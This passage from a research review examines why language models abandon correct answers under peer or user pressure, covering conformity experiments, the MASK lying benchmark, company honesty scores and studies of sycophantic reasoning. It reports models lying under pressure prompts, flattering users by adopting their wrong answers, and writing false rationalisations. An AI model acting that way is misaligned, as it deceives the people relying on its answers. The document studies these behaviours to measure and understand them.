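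(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁷) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁷) ≈ 4.8

instead of 377. The table shows how likely the model should then think it is that New York is farther north.

| Participants who all say New York | They certainly worked separately | 10% chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 23% | 7.2% |
| 7 | 79% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 98% | 3.1% |

If the participants may share a source, agreement among four of them is more convincing than agreement among ten. Ten people who are each wrong 30 percent of the time would rarely all agree if they worked separately, so their agreement suggests a shared source. This may partly explain why conformity levelled off beyond three opponents in Asch's experiments and beyond five participants in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's. GPT-6 Sol's average shifts were smaller with ten participants than with five.

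Dependence between answers is a practical problem when the peers are also AI models. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes a way to combine agents' answers while discounting correlated ones, and cites large-scale evidence that models from the same provider tend to make the same errors. The same answer from seven copies of one model may therefore be little more evidence than an answer from one copy.

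Hu and Qu tested whether two small models distinguish repetition from separate testimony. In one version, each line asserting the wrong answer came from a different named person. The models abandoned 51.3 percent of their correct answers after one such line and 62.7 percent after six, a sensible increase given that more people had vouched for the wrong answer. When the lines had no source, the models abandoned 91.6 percent of their correct answers after one line and 74.7 percent after six identical ones.

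One unattributed sentence outweighed six named witnesses, probably because the models took "The answer is B" for something like an answer key. In Hu and Qu's main experiment, six unattributed lines also overturned more than half of the answers to which the models had given a probability above 99 percent. Small models are often overconfident, so their real accuracy on those questions may have been lower. Still, the models gave their new, wrong answers an average probability of 92 percent, far more than six lines without a source justify.

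A model may yield more to larger groups because it weighs their answers as evidence or because it tends to copy repeated text. Under Bayes' rule, each independent answer multiplies the odds by some factor, and a habit of copying could have exactly the same effect. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change how much evidence the answers provide while leaving the repeated text nearly unchanged.

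### One dissenter

A dissenter is a partial test of this kind. If one of the seven participants says Rome, that answer cancels one of the other six and leaves a net five for New York. If the participants certainly worked separately, the probability of New York falls from 79 to 41 percent. But if the model had allowed for the possibility that all seven were repeating a single source, the dissent rules that out, and the probability rises from 4.6 to 41 percent. So a truthful dissenter can, in principle, make the remaining six more convincing.

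Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a dissenting peer reduces conformity in 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's line task, with the lines drawn as rows of characters. They asked each model only questions it had answered correctly alone. When seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time. When the fourth peer gave the correct answer instead, the rate was 14.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Soffer and colleagues contrast this with Asch's first report, in which a single truthful partner cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent.

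Small and large models differed, which the average does not show. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the wrong peers as more of the seven peers told the truth.

| Correct peers out of seven | Models up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
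| 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

In Asch's experiments, a single dissenting partner lowered subjects' conformity by more than four-fifths. The first correct peer lowered the large models' conformity by only about a sixth. In the small and medium-sized models, conformity fell most steeply as the correct peers approached and then reached a majority.

If the models conformed to avoid standing alone, the first ally should have reduced their conformity most, so these curves count against that kind of normative influence. The models seem to respond more to the number of peers giving an answer, which fits both a rough weighing of evidence and a tendency to copy the most common answer. Counting peers cannot explain why conformity rose in five of the 12 models after one peer told the truth, by as much as 9.6 points in Qwen 2.5 7B. A model could reasonably conform more if it inferred from the dissent that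 the peers had worked separately. But when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, no model's conformity rose by more than 1.2 points. Reasoning should have made that inference easier, so careful inference seems an unlikely cause.

Other experiments with dissenters have produced conflicting results. In Weng and colleagues' study, conformity in Qwen2 72B rose from about 30 to 40 percent in one setting when the majority shrank from six peers to five, while Llama 3 70B conformed much less. Soffer and colleagues cite one study using questions about images, in which even a few correct peers reduced conformity, and another using multiple-choice questions, in which a single correct peer increased it in most models.

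Like Asch, Zhu and colleagues added a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer. This clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. The result resembles the human one. However, the dissenter did not support the right answer, and it did not make an audience easier to face, since the models were not told that anyone was watching. It may have made the majority look less reliable, or interrupted a run of identical answers.

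### Peers with group labels

Soffer and colleagues also changed who the peers were while keeping their answers the same. In one version, the prompt included the line "You have been assigned to Group Blue" and labelled each peer blue or green. In another, the peers were AI assistants like the model or human participants. In a third, they belonged to the model's own family, such as Llama or Qwen, or were GPT models.

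The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the wrong majority, averaged over the three kinds of label. Without labels, 13.3 percent of answers followed the wrong majority.

| Wrong majority | All seven wrong | Correct peer from the model's group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| The other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

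The models followed their own group more than unlabelled peers and the other group less. A truthful outsider made them follow a wrong majority of their own group even more often. The effect of the colours is the hardest to justify as a use of evidence, because a colour label is unrelated to what a peer knows about science. Conformity still fell to 4.2 percent when all seven wrong peers had the other colour. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results, so the effect depended on whether the peers' colour matched the model's.

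The results with model-family labels support the same conclusion. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to peers labelled as their own family than to unlabelled peers, although the average increase was not statistically significant. Models of the same family are likely to share errors, so their agreement should count for less. Conformity fell to 6.9 percent when the majority was labelled as GPT models.

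Soffer and colleagues argue that a trained habit of pleasing users might make a model agree with people, but would not explain why it agrees less with a green participant than with an unlabelled one. They think models more likely learned this pattern from human writing, which often describes people trusting insiders and doubting strangers.

That explanation fits role adoption, since the prompt gives the model a place in a group and the model may answer as a loyal member would. It also resembles what Kelman called identification. An experiment by Abrams and colleagues inspired the design. In it, people's public conformity was 58 percent with their own group and 8 percent with another, compared with 32 percent without labels. But Soffer and colleagues never varied whether the group would see the model's answer, so their experiment cannot show whether the models' loyalty was public or private.

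The label effects mostly disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. It was 8.1 percent when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6 percent when it came from the other group, and neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. If a loyal role had guided the models' judgments, the label effects should have persisted more strongly through a few sentences of reasoning.

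Some labels may have worked as evidence. In a further test, Soffer and colleagues described the peers as AI systems that either had or lacked a safety credential, such as having passed an audit, and did not say whether the model had one. Conformity was 19.6 percent when the wrong peers had the credential and 6.2 percent when they did not. A safety audit does not test knowledge of science, but passing one might reasonably count as evidence that a system is better made. Loyalty cannot explain the difference, because the test did not assign the model to either group.

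### Yielding when certain and when unsure

People who treat others' answers as evidence should rely on them more when unsure of their own. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced a framework called MUSE to test this in models. To gauge a model's uncertainty, they asked it the same question up to 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, rather than relying on the confidence it reported.

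The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each answer's share of the runs. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same, about 0.47 if they split 90 to 10, and 1 if they split evenly between two options. Guo and colleagues then had the model choose from four options, offered it a new, wrong fifth option, and asked it to decide between its first choice and the new option.

They tested seven models on difficult questions about medicine, economics and business. On the economics questions, the models switched to the new option an average of 10.1 percent of the time if their answers had never varied, and 37.6 percent if they had. For medical diagnosis, the figures were 29.0 and 39.6 percent. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern in economics (5.5 and 21.9 percent) but barely in diagnosis (16.6 and 18.1 percent).

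Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and liken it to normative influence. They liken the extra switching under uncertainty to informational influence. The second comparison is reasonable. It is not conclusive, because Deutsch and Gerard also expected uncertain people to give in more easily to social pressure.

The first comparison is weaker. The main experiment used the wording "Consider this alternative option", which expresses nobody's opinion, so a model that switches after reading it isn't agreeing with a stated view. It may still take the suggestion as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Identical answers also don't prove complete certainty, because a model that gives a different answer 3 percent of the time would still produce 100 identical answers about one time in 20.

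Guo and colleagues' other results also suggest that some of the switching at zero entropy was a response to evidence. The models switched more often when they had found the suggested answer more plausible than other wrong answers. If the switching had been only an attempt to please, plausibility should have mattered less. Attributing the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists also increased switching at zero entropy in several models. This could be deference to rank, but it could also be a response to evidence, since a physician's opinion is good evidence about a diagnosis.

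### A private clue against other people's choices

If the prompt states how reliable each piece of information is, researchers can calculate what a reasonable model should conclude. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical version, a patient had either appendicitis or diverticulitis, with equal probability at first. The model received one symptom that pointed to the correct illness two-thirds of the time, then the diagnoses of one to three colleagues who were each right equally often.

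The models responded sensibly to stronger evidence. When the symptom and the colleagues together made one illness 67, 80 or 89 percent likely, the models that chose it reported average confidence of 66, 77 and 86 percent. This is good evidence that models can treat other people's answers as information. But they reasoned step by step from probabilities in the prompt, so they may have treated the task as a probability exercise, which would be a poor guide to how they respond to seven participants of unknown reliability.

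In some trials, the private clue and the peers' answers cancelled out exactly, for example when the symptom suggested appendicitis and the only colleague said diverticulitis. A model that weighs both equally should then have no preference. The models followed the private clue 54 percent of the time in the medical version, 61 percent in an investment version, where each source was right 70 percent of the time, and 40 percent in a legal version, where each was right 55 percent of the time.

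Zhong et al. also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, with 1 as the correct weight. In the legal version, the models gave the private clue a weight of 0.81 and a colleague's opinion a weight of about 1.55. Zhong et al. interpret this excessive reliance on colleagues as a "normative-like" effect that appears under high uncertainty.

That conclusion goes too far because the weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, which makes the effect look larger than it is. The weights can be converted back into accuracies by calculating how reliable a source would have to be to justify its influence.

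| Version | Stated accuracy of every source | The private clue had the influence of a source that is right | A colleague had the influence of a source that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% of the time | 58% of the time |
| Medical | 67% | 60% of the time | 61% of the time |
| Investment | 70% | 67% of the time | 65% of the time |

The models gave a legal colleague who is right 55 percent of the time the weight due to one who is right 58 percent of the time. In the other versions, they gave colleagues too little weight. All three results would follow, without any desire for approval, if the models started from an estimate of about 60 percent accuracy and adjusted only partly to the figure in the prompt. The level of uncertainty also changed only when the story did, so the legal setting itself may have caused the difference.

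The models in Zhong and colleagues' study gave almost the same weight to human and AI colleagues, whereas Soffer and colleagues found that wrong AI peers persuaded models somewhat more than wrong human peers did. Zhong and colleagues stated the accuracy of both kinds of colleague and had the models reason first. Either step could have removed a preference based on the human or AI label.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) studied information cascades, in which people ignore their own evidence and follow the choices of those before them. Its language-model agents overreacted to private clues that contradicted their existing view, so they needed a stronger public consensus than a perfect Bayesian would before they joined a cascade.

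### The user's opinion and a stranger's

A user's opinion could influence a model differently from a stranger's, because the user reads the reply. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by asking models for probabilities about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country. The models estimated each probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a prediction from a named third party, and then with the same prediction from the user.

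The third party's opinion serves as a control because anyone's opinion can count as evidence. If a model's estimate moves further for the user's opinion than for a stranger's, the difference may reflect sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues measured these movements in log-odds. In GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion added 0.32 and attributing it to the user added only another 0.08, which together would move an estimate of 50 percent to about 60 percent. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's would have moved the same estimate to about 76 percent.

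So most of GPT-4o mini's shift could have been informational, while nearly all of Llama's depended on the opinion being the user's. None of the other Bayesian studies comes as close to separating the two influences. The separation is imperfect because a user who describes a situation may know more about it than a stranger. Atwell and colleagues also point out that mentioning only one outside opinion can hint at what the user thinks.

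They then compared the models' estimates with what Bayes' rule requires. They asked each model for its initial probability of an outcome X, written P(X), and for the probability of a piece of evidence E if X was true and if it was false. From these they calculated

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

and compared the result with the probability that the model actually gave after seeing the evidence. This tests whether a model's own estimates are consistent, so it works for moral questions that have no agreed answer.

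The user's opinion increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. Sycophancy can therefore improve an estimate by accident. But the Bayesian calculation includes only the evidence E and gives the user's opinion no weight. If the user knows something relevant, the model's estimate should move beyond the calculated figure, and this measure would count some of that movement as error. The comparison with a third party is therefore more informative about conformity than the Bayesian error.

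### Stakes for being right

The human experiments offer a clearer way to distinguish the two influences. In Baron and colleagues' study, a reward for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. No published experiment on language models appears to have tested this interaction. Bito and colleagues' performance review raised the stakes of a vote that had no right answer, and Mansuri and colleagues' instructions emphasising team cohesion rewarded agreement as well as accuracy. Guo and colleagues used medical questions, where mistakes can be dangerous, but did not tell the models that anything depended on the answer.

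The nearest evidence comes from an instruction that emphasises accuracy without mentioning consequences. Weng and colleagues asked two models to double-check their answers in the setting where peers had been right on earlier questions and were now wrong. Conformity fell from 44.4 to 22.8 percent in Llama 3 70B but rose from 30.5 to 45.0 percent in Qwen2 72B. As with people, an appeal to accuracy can raise or lower conformity. But Weng and colleagues did not report whether the direction depended on question difficulty, so the result may show only that the two models respond differently to a request to check.

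A proper test would use questions that are easy or hard for the particular model, which researchers could establish by asking each question many times, as Guo and colleagues did. The peers would give the same wrong answer in every version. Half the prompts would describe the exercise as practice, and the other half would say that engineers will rely on the answer. If F is the rate of false answers, the quantity of interest is

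[F(hard, high stakes) − F(hard, low stakes)] − [F(easy, high stakes) − F(easy, low stakes)]

This figure was positive for Baron and colleagues' participants. A positive figure for a model would suggest that it had been withholding correct answers on easy questions and relying on others' answers for help on hard ones. A model that merely copies others' answers should produce a figure near zero.

High stakes might also change how well the model answers without peers, so the researchers would need to test every version that way too and subtract those errors. They would also have to control how long the model reasons. Asking for an explanation halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, and a model that reads about a spacecraft may think for longer before it answers. Fewer false answers on the easy questions could then mean that the extra thought helped the model work out the answer,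 rather than that it already knew the answer and now had a reason to say it. If false answers fell only when the model expected the group to see its reply, that would be evidence for public compliance over extra thought.

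## Comparing pressured answers with unpressured answers, reasoning and actions

A model that gives a false answer while still believing the true one might show this by answering correctly when nothing pushes it towards the falsehood, by acting on the truth, or by writing the truth in its reasoning before it answers. Researchers have compared false answers with all three. AI companies now routinely publish comparisons of pressured and unpressured answers as a measure of their models' honesty.

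### How MASK identifies a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wanted to separate lies from mistakes. A model that knows little will say many false things without lying, so counting false statements is not enough. Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a proposition that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The test then has four steps:

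1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to assert something false. In an invented example, the model works for a campaign that claims to have almost abolished poverty, and has to write a press statement.
2. Outside that scenario, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
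3. Another model reads all the replies and records what each one asserts about the proposition, if anything.
4. A program compares the pressured statement, S, with the neutral answers. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief, B. If S contradicts B, the model has lied.

The test does not count a reply as a lie if it is evasive, or if the model's neutral answers conflict, since the model then has no belief to contradict. Comparing the model's belief (B) with the facts gives a separate accuracy score.

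Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when under no direct pressure to lie, if it also answers related questions consistently. This definition resembles the working sense of belief in the first section, but it covers only what a model says, not what it does.

In the main results from March 2025, lying rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 percent. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lied more often, so ignorance does not explain these figures. This was partly because small models often had no consistent belief to contradict, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after the researchers excluded those cases. Results also varied when the same prompt was repeated. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least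 once on 42.1 percent of the prompts.

### Where the belief comes from

MASK measures a model's belief in a conversation without the pressure, so it cannot distinguish compliance (giving an answer without believing it) from acceptance (coming to believe it). A retest in a new session has the same limitation. If a model normally says that sound cannot cross a vacuum, but says that it can after reading seven wrong answers, MASK records a lie whether or not those answers convinced the model.

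Ren and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out prompts that claimed new evidence or presented a well-researched thesis, because these might change the model's belief or make it less certain. For the remaining prompts, it is usually reasonable to call a contradiction a lie. The same rule would exclude most conformity experiments, though, because other people's answers are themselves evidence. MASK therefore makes public compliance a realistic possibility, since models contradicted what they otherwise say when given a reason to, but it does not show that a model was complying when it agreed with a group.

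Some MASK prompts also contain falsehoods that the model could copy. One kind asks the model to continue an unfinished draft that already includes falsehoods. Another asks it to confirm a false statement it has already made. In both, the model could repeat the falsehood without any intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues relied on the scenarios to create that intention and did not test for it separately.

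They did run one check inside the pressured conversation, which is more useful here than the main score. After GPT-4o had answered a pressure prompt, they asked it whether its statement had been true, in a question meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned character. The pressure prompt and the model's reply were still in the context. GPT-4o's answer matched the benchmark's label in 83.6 percent of the cases labeled clearly honest or clearly a lie.

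GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of all cases and was clearly honest in 21.8 percent, so if the check used all of these cases, about two-thirds of them were lies. Even if every mismatch was a lie that GPT-4o failed to admit, it must have admitted about three-quarters of its lies. The admitted lies disappeared when the role ended, although the text that had prompted them remained, as compliance and role adoption predict but private acceptance does not. The result is limited to prompts chosen because they should not change a model's mind. Researchers could run the same check after seven participants have given a wrong answer, where private acceptance is a serious possibility.

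### Scores of newer models

Companies report much lower lying rates for their own 2026 models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. It suggests the newer model may be more honest because it follows instructions better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4 percent for that model and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

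The lowest figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which reports dishonesty of 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6 and 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5. But xAI had changed the scoring so that a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role rather than stating a genuine belief. The fall from 27 percent to below 2 percent could therefore be due to better training, the new rule or both. To find out, xAI would have to score the same model under both rules.

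The new rule distinguishes role adoption from lying, which is sensible if the question is whether a model deceives people. A model's lying rate depends heavily on this distinction. A model that writes a false press statement for an imaginary campaign could count as lying under the old rule and as acting under the new one, even though its words and its neutral answers are the same.

### Positions and actions after a long conversation

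Another approach is to check whether a model's actions change along with its answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' positions and actions before and after giving them something to discuss or read. That text was still in the context during the second measurement.

In the debates, two models from different companies started with opposing views on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a questionable request. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform in a public square without their loudspeaker and projection permits, which a backlog has delayed. A separate persuasion task lasted ten rounds, and only one model tried to change the other's mind. In the reading and research tasks, models read long political texts or searched online for related material, and nobody tried to persuade the models.

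Geng and colleagues measured the model's stated position by making it choose between two opposing statements. They measured its behaviour by asking what it would do in a concrete situation or by giving it software tools to complete a task. A different model, GPT-5 mini, then judged which position the action reflected. The table shows how often each measure changed, in percent.

| Model | Position after debate | Action after debate | Position after research | Action after research | Position after reading | Action after reading |
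|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 1.7 | 9.9 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 10.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 9.5 | 23.6 | 13.0 | 25.6 |

Both the models' stated positions and their actions changed after a debate. If the models had been paying lip service, their actions should have stayed the same. GPT-5's actions changed less often than its positions, so some of its agreement may have been insincere, but Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its positions.

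The timing of the changes also fits poorly with the idea that the models agreed only outwardly. In a further test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 received between two and ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. Their stated positions changed early and then settled, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If the models had agreed only to be polite, there would be no reason for their later decisions to change too.

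A comparison of persuasion techniques also suggests that agreement under social pressure is not only outward. One technique used facts and research, which resembles informational influence. Another appealed to what most people think or to social expectations that a person could be judged for breaking, which is partly normative. If social expectations produced only outward agreement, the second technique should have changed GPT-5's positions but changed its actions less often than the first. But its actions changed 43.9 percent of the time after appeals to norms and 43.3 percent after appeals to facts. However, what most people think can also be evidence, so the two techniques overlap.

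### Why a changed action is not proof of belief

The percentages do not show that positions and actions changed on the same questions. After a debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its positions and 40.6 percent of its actions. These add up to less than 100, so the two may never have changed on the same dilemma. After persuasion with facts, the figures were 72.7 and 43.3 percent, so if they cover the same questions, both must have changed on at least 16 percent of them. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice.

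Many of the actions differed little from statements. In the street artist case, the model was told it was a city official and said what it would decide. In one reply, it approved the performance but added limits on hours, noise, crowd size and the number of events. The judge recorded this as support for the artists, although it could almost as easily have been recorded as a compromise between the two sides.

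The tool tasks involve actions as well as words, but their results can be hard to interpret. In one, the model works at a border checkpoint and must decide whether to admit a business traveller with missing documents. It denied entry, and the judge took this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who favours open borders might make the same decision because the rules require documents.

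The questions also had no factually correct answers. A model that changes its mind about a street performance after hearing good arguments has not said anything false, and perhaps it should change its mind. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation can affect a model's decisions, but it does not show that a model will act on a plainly false claim, such as the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum.

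Role adoption is another possible explanation, since the earlier conversation was still in the context. A model that has spent ten rounds conceding to an advocate of free expression may continue as someone who favours free expression, both when giving opinions and when acting as a city official. Some evidence from the reading task supports this. Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences in each text that were most relevant to a political question. After reading the masked conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position 90 percent of the time on a small set of questions. The researchers concluded that a text's overall framing mattered more than specific information about the topic. This result is easier to explain if the model had picked up a political outlook than if particular arguments had convinced it, although a long book also contains many indirect arguments.

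Finally, a model's actions can contradict its stated beliefs even without pressure. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, then showed them prediction market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side its stated belief favoured in more than 79 percent of cases, and for the GPT models the figure was often below half. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple problems such as a coin toss, so they understood the task.

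The market odds summarise many people's opinions, so they may have changed the models' beliefs, or a model's stated probability may generally be a poor guide to its behaviour. In either case, a mismatch between what a model says and what it does is weak evidence of compliance unless the mismatch grows when someone is watching.

### Reasoning that changes along with the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model knows the right answer but gives a false one to please someone, the reasoning might contain the right answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in five models that answered questions about images. The questions involved reading clocks, interpreting pathology slides, solving maths problems with diagrams and avoiding stereotypes about people in photographs.

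The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. A user then asserted a wrong answer as a plain statement, a personal belief, a firm conviction, the view of an authority or the view of other people. The assertion came either with the question or after the model had answered it, in which case the user also asked the model to reconsider. A panel of three models judged separately whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed with the user's wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of responses whose final answer matched the user's wrong one.

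| Model | Together: only the answer yielded | Together: reasoning and answer yielded | Afterwards: only the answer yielded | Afterwards: reasoning and answer yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.4 | 42.5 | 0.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 0.1 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.5 | 15.6 | 0.5 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.3 | 58.8 | 0.1 | 54.0 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 0.1 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |

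For every model, at least 96 percent of the responses that adopted the user's answer had also accepted it in their reasoning. Responses that kept to the correct answer until the end of the reasoning and then gave a false one were extremely rare.

"Yielded" covers two very different kinds of reasoning, so this evidence may count less strongly against public compliance than it seems to. If a clock shows twenty to four and the user says it is a quarter past eight, one model might correctly write that the clock shows twenty to four but accept the user's correction anyway. Another might decide that it had confused the two hands and wrongly conclude that the clock shows a quarter past eight. The judges would count both as reasoning that had yielded, because both treat the user's claim as a reason to change the conclusion.

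Islam and colleagues separated these cases to some extent by finding where the reasoning first went wrong. On the clock questions, the first error was in the description of the image in 86 to 100 percent of cases, so the falsehood had changed what the models reported seeing. On the stereotype questions, the first error usually came when the model referred to the user's opinion (64 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model), so the models were mainly deferring to the user.

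These percentages are less reliable than those in the table. Human annotators agreed closely with the judges on whether a model had given in during its reasoning, but much less on where it began to give in. The clock results also come from very few images, because the models were poor at reading clocks even without pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had read only nine correctly, and Mistral Small 4 only one.

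When the question and assertion arrived together, a plain statement produced a false answer 57.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 45.1 percent for an appeal to authority and 39.8 percent for the view of other people. This agrees with Hu and Qu's finding that an unattributed "The answer is B" could outweigh several named witnesses. If approval-seeking were the main cause of the false answers, a bare assertion should not have been more effective than the opinion of a group.

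Answering first helped only some models. Grok 4.2 Reasoning adopted the user's answer much less often when its own correct answer and reasoning were already in the conversation. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects likewise conformed less when they had written down their judgment. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's answer more often when it had answered first. Being asked to reconsider may have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

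### The sentences that change an answer

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) examined such reasoning one sentence at a time. It tested four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions that each model usually answered correctly. Before asking the question, the user talked about something personal, such as exam nerves or a family tragedy, and then suggested a wrong answer.

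To find out which sentences mattered, Duszenko stopped the reasoning just before a sentence and let the model finish it 20 times. The model then finished it another 20 times from just after the sentence. The importance of the sentence is

share of correct answers without the sentence − share of correct answers with it

If the difference was at least 50 percentage points, Duszenko called the sentence a sycophantic anchor.

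One question asked which geological events are most common along the boundaries of tectonic plates. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The user had said earlier that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning began well, but then it wrote a sentence that mentioned the village, noted that plate boundaries under the ocean cause tsunamis, and leaned towards the user's answer. After that sentence, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it (assuming the reported logarithms are natural). The sentence combined sympathy for the user with a real fact about tsunamis, so it is hard to tell which changed the answer.

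Duszenko had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1,462 anchors from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the sentence does | Share of anchors |
|---|---|
| Gives plausible but incorrect reasons | 41% |
| Accepts the user's answer explicitly | 22% |
| Expresses confusion, then settles on the wrong answer | 18% |
| Misapplies a real scientific idea | 7% |
| Puts supporting the user ahead of being correct | 6% |
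| Admits that the answer fits poorly but chooses it anyway | 6% |

In about half of these sentences, the model supported the falsehood with bad reasons or by misusing a scientific idea. In only 6 percent, it openly admitted that the user's answer fitted poorly, and this category is the closest to knowing compliance. Another 6 percent resemble role adoption. In one of them, the model wrote that it wanted to stay encouraging because the user was making progress in biology.

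The categories are only approximate, because Claude Opus 4.5 classified each sentence without the question or the rest of the reasoning. For example, it labelled a true sentence about bacteria living almost everywhere, from the deep ocean to hot springs, as a false rationalisation. Whether that sentence was a bad reason depends on the question.

Anchors were most common 5 to 15 percent of the way through the reasoning, but an early move towards the falsehood evidently did not always settle the answer. There were more than 14 anchors for each of the model's 101 wrong responses. Since each one lowered the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points, that chance must often have recovered before falling again.

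### Written reasoning as a private record

In both studies, models argued for the false answer far more often than they stated the true answer and openly ignored it. This would be good evidence of acceptance if their reasoning were an honest private record, but there are several reasons to doubt that it was.

A model's reasoning can leave out what actually affected its answer. Chen and colleagues, cited by Islam and colleagues, found that reasoning models often did not mention the hints that had determined their conclusions, and that hints about a user's opinion were among those they mentioned least. A model could therefore adopt an answer because the user wanted it, then write reasoning that discusses only the subject of the question. Asch's subjects similarly underestimated how often they had followed the majority, but the experimenter could ask them further questions about what they had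 seen.

A model may also have learned in training that convincing explanations earn approval, and may produce one even when no user will read its reasoning. In that case, an argument for the falsehood would be part of the compliance. The absence of an objection in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

A stated objection is more informative but still ambiguous. When gpt-oss-120B named the correct line in Bose's experiment and then chose the majority's line, its reasoning showed that it could identify the right answer but didn't show why it gave a different one.

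### Whether later steps use the falsehood

Experiments that change a model's reasoning avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on whether that reasoning is sincere. In the most informative one, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had yielded to all five forms of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, kept the user's assertion, and had the model write only a final answer.

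If the models were only complying publicly, this should make little difference. They would already have the right answer and be giving the wrong one because of the user, who is still there. But on the maths problems, 79.2 percent of the false answers became correct. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.2 Reasoning corrected almost all of theirs, and GPT-5.4 Mini about half. The false answers therefore seem to have depended on false steps in the working, as they would if the model had accepted the user's claim and reasoned from it.

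On the pathology questions, the same replacement corrected only 31.4 percent of cases. In the rest, the model still gave the user's answer even with its own correct reasoning in the context. This could be compliance or trust. Trust is plausible because someone with a pathology slide may know more about it than a model does, and a short description of the image gives the model less to rely on than a complete calculation.

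The replacement may have worked partly because models tend to continue text consistently. If the restored reasoning ended with the correct answer, the model would be likely to repeat it. But that should have helped with pathology too, so it probably does not explain the whole difference. A useful further test would be to insert the false reasoning into a conversation in which no user has suggested an answer. If the model still gave the false answer, the falsehood would be affecting its conclusions even when there was no user to agree with.

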